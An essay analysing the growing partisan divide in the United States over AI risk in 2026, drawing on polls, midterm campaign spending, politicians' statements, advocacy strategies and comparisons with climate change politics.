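In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin's survey found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to think AI very or extremely risky for society. Polls from a year later show a clear gap. In a mid-October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, including 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

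The table also includes results from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
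| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Federal government does too little to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Government should do more, rather than leave it to companies | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
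| Opposed to a new data centre nearby | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 81% | 58% | 23 |

None of these questions matches Wisconsin's, so the answers can't show how far the parties moved apart in a year. Democrats are more worried on every measure, but most Republicans agree with them about regulation, safety and local data centres. More than twice as many Republicans want more regulation as see a high risk of extinction. Those who want more regulation may have other dangers in mind, since majorities in both parties see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems.

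Voters have not settled on a party to trust with AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Different methods could explain the change. In an October poll, 26 per cent trusted Democrats more, 19 per cent trusted Republicans more and 49 per cent trusted neither.

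Republicans were also unsure about Trump's AI policy in mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent approved of his work as president but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, on which 42 per cent had no opinion. A month later, the ABC poll found that 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, as did 49 per cent of other Republicans, or roughly 68 per cent overall. Some Republicans may have come round to Trump's view, but almost everyone in the ABC poll gave an opinion, which suggests that it pressed undecided people to choose.

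### Where politicians stand

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He compared the warnings with what he called the "Global Warming Scam" and accused Democrats of promoting them, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. A Republican with no view on AI could learn from these posts what her party's leader thought of the warnings and which party he blamed for them.

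ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He took the executives' request as a sign of poor business sense, not of sincerity. His adviser David Sacks instead suggested that the companies were acting selfishly, out of fear of lawsuits if their products caused a serious cyberattack.

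At the end of September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord that lets the companies police themselves. Trump did not accept binding rules, but it is harder to call a danger wholly imaginary after signing an agreement to control it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had already softened the president's words. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson explained that the hoax Trump meant was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years.

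Other Republicans in Congress have gone further. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to make biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

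Democratic leaders have mostly urged their party to take up AI as an issue. Barack Obama wanted it at the centre of the party's agenda before the 2028 presidential primaries. Hillary Clinton said AI had become too dangerous for partisanship, and praised Trump's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines as a model for an AI commission. After the midterm elections in November, the progressive congressman Greg Casar said the new Democratic majority in the House must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

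Republicans can support Clinton's appeal more easily than Casar's, which they can reject as an opponent's slogan. Neither party is close to the near-unanimity that had large effects on Cohen's students, and the most important division among politicians may be between Trump and other Republicans. Trump has far more influence over the party's voters than Thune or Obernolte, so the public could divide along party lines even if Congress does not.

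### What the campaign money bought

Two funding networks fought over AI regulation in the midterms, and both supported candidates from each party. Public First, which favours stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and receives money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

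Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These figures are weak evidence of either network's influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Leading the Future had its clearest success in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

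The Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, after two committees backed by the AI industry spent $4.8 million supporting her (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's 41 winners unless it refers mainly to contested races. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses don't prove that voters were punishing the AI industry.

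The exit polls also suggest caution, because many voters can dislike something their party's leader supports without changing their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most people who opposed a local one voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

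Individual donors were more partisan than the networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. If this continues, Republicans will have a financial reason to oppose regulation, and Democrats will have an electoral reason to attack the industry. But donations don't always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

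### Joint warnings about AI

The broadest cross-party warning about AI came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The first 800 or so signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed.

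No such ban followed. Most of the prominent political signatories were former officials or commentators with no seats to lose, like the four men who called for abolishing nuclear weapons. Serving politicians have preferred narrower measures, such as Trahan and Obernolte's auditors. The statement may have made joint appearances easier, since Bannon later shared a platform with Bernie Sanders, but the two could have done so without it.

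ControlAI, a British campaign group, has had more success with serving politicians. Its staff briefed members of Parliament individually and asked them to sign a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction from AI and calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

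The campaign has not yet produced a law. Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but its AI bill stalled. Labour signatories were therefore asking their own government to keep a promise, which is easier than opposing its policy. Browne and Goldsmith also sit in the House of Lords, whose members do not stand for election. Britain may be an unusually easy place to form such an alliance, since the Covid experiment by Flores and colleagues found that party had almost no effect there.

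### Talking to policymakers

Some advocates would rather persuade officials than build a popular movement. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation. He fears that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. A popular movement may also rally behind demands that make poor policy, such as a halt to data centres, and stop focusing on extinction.

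Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result. If people who worry about extinction have no such group, lawmakers can leave their concerns out. Politicians may also agree with an expert in private but do nothing in public, like the House Republicans who told Bob Inglis that something had to be done about the climate.

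Private persuasion can also create suspicion. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell whether advocates who raise money and make deals in private want safety or power. This approach probably works best while few voters care about a subject. By November 2026, politicians already had strong electoral reasons to take positions on AI, whatever experts told them privately.

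### Keeping experts out of other arguments

A campaigner at ControlAI advises AI experts to say nothing in public about unrelated politics. He argues that people listen to these experts for their knowledge, so an expert who comments on another dispute changes few minds and drives away everyone on the other side. Opponents can later quote the remark to discredit the expert and his colleagues. The campaigner points to an interview in which Hinton began talking about politics and Sanders, who probably agreed with him, kept steering him back to AI.

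Critics say the advice that experts keep quiet about their politics is folk wisdom presented as a lesson from experience, and that it comes from a professional class that has itself lost public trust. They add that people are good at guessing a silent expert's politics, and that openness might do less harm than obvious evasion.

The first complaint is overstated, because experiments by Zhang and by Alabrese and colleagues found that endorsements and political posts reduce experts' credibility, although neither tested warnings about AI. The second has some support, because conservatives were warier than others of Kotcher's fictional climate scientist even when he advocated nothing. Experts also can't stay neutral by keeping silent on other subjects once a president has called their warning a hoax, because repeating the warning then contradicts one party's leader.

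### A separate case for each side

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a conservative case against superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. He told his audience that superintelligence would threaten the dignity of work by causing mass unemployment, and would threaten marriage through artificial companions. He has said he would talk to liberals about inequality instead, because people listen when a danger threatens something they already value. He does not want AI safety to be a left-wing or right-wing cause.

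Some AI safety advocates thought the speech worked against this aim. Miller had presented AI as the project of people hostile to conservative and religious life, and he included among them the rationalists, a community that has produced many of the warnings about AI. Liberals who heard that conservatives regarded AI as a liberal cause might decide to support it, and some might even like the idea that it could hurt conservatives. Speakers can't limit a message to one audience when anyone can watch the speech online.

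One critic suggested that Miller could have made the same point without an enemy by telling conservatives that even liberals now worry about people who prefer chatbots to human relationships, and that the two sides agree on this subject. This version would keep his appeal to marriage. It might excite a partisan crowd less, and nobody has tested either version. But given how Republicans reacted to Democratic cues on climate change, an advocate should want good evidence before telling one side that the danger comes from the other.

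Geoffrey Miller wants people to stigmatise those who build superintelligence, because he thinks laws and treaties will come too slowly. This stigma need not be partisan, but it would fall on people at the companies whose warnings and admissions have supplied much of the evidence.

### Mobilising voters

McCoy and John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the public, accept that AI is already political and want voters to fight for stricter rules. Sherman imagines an Ohio family in which the father worries about his job, a teenager confides in a chatbot and a data centre is going up behind the school. He would start with those concerns and then raise the risk of extinction, because he thinks advocates who talk only about extinction are making no progress.

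Some evidence supports starting warnings with harms other than extinction. In early 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did the least to make them willing to act, and environmental harm did the most. Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes have found that reading about existential risk does not make people less concerned about immediate harms, so people can be concerned about both.

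They may be harder to combine in a bill. Leicht expects a coalition with many causes to give up its demands on extinction risk to win others. A lawmaker could satisfy most of Sherman's Ohio family by restricting chatbots for children and moving the data centre. The coalition could also become a wing of the Democratic Party. McCoy blames "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", which resembles Casar's language after the election.

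A Democratic movement would have trouble passing a strong law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the midterms, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The spokesman has an interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he is right about the votes. But voters' opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed their tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. Mobilisation can therefore put pressure on Republicans too, if its leaders don't make them feel unwelcome.

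### How far AI resembles climate change

Trump has already linked warnings about AI to climate change for his supporters by calling both a hoax. The partisan divide on AI in 2026 resembles the one on climate change around the turn of the century, when the parties differed by 14 points on worry about warming and 20 points on its cause. The gap on extinction from AI is 16 points. But the climate gap widened over most of two decades, while the AI gap may have opened within a year. AI now dominates political and public discussion of technology, so there is less time to prevent a split.

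Warnings about AI are easier to keep nonpartisan than warnings about climate change because the remedy would burden fewer people. Cutting emissions affects nearly everyone, whereas limits on the most advanced AI would fall first on a few companies and their investors, and most people could keep using the chatbots they have. Such limits should provoke less solution aversion, and most Republicans want more regulation of AI. However, share prices slipped when executives proposed a slowdown, so limits could also affect the many Americans who hold shares through their pensions.

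The climate and AI debates both involve a fear of losing to a rival country. In 1997 the Senate unanimously rejected any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, including China. Johnson now opposes a moratorium on AI because he thinks China would overtake the United States. A politician who makes that argument can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose slowing it down, just as Reagan's Defense Department accepted the theory of nuclear winter but rejected Carl Sagan's remedy.

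Fossil fuel companies funded doubt about climate science, whereas several heads of AI companies have warned the public about their own products. A Republican can't easily dismiss Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as enemies of business. But the industry is divided, sometimes within one company. Altman supported a slower pace, while his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman had given $25 million to a network fighting strict regulation. After employees objected, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown and has agreed with Trump that there is too much alarm.

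AI also produces incidents that people can see. No single storm proves that the climate is changing, which may be why Brulle and colleagues found no measurable effect of extreme weather on concern. The attack on Hugging Face had a known culprit, and hearing about it alarmed Engagious's conservative listeners. But an incident that is strong evidence of the harm it caused is weaker evidence of a larger one. Americans now worry much more about hacking than about extinction, with 73 per cent seeing a high risk of hacking and 33 per cent a high risk of extinction.

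Visible harm does not keep a subject from becoming partisan. Covid-19 killed huge numbers of Americans in both parties, yet the parties divided over vaccination. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A worse attack would convince more people that AI can do serious damage, but their leaders could still tell them that the other party was exaggerating the danger.
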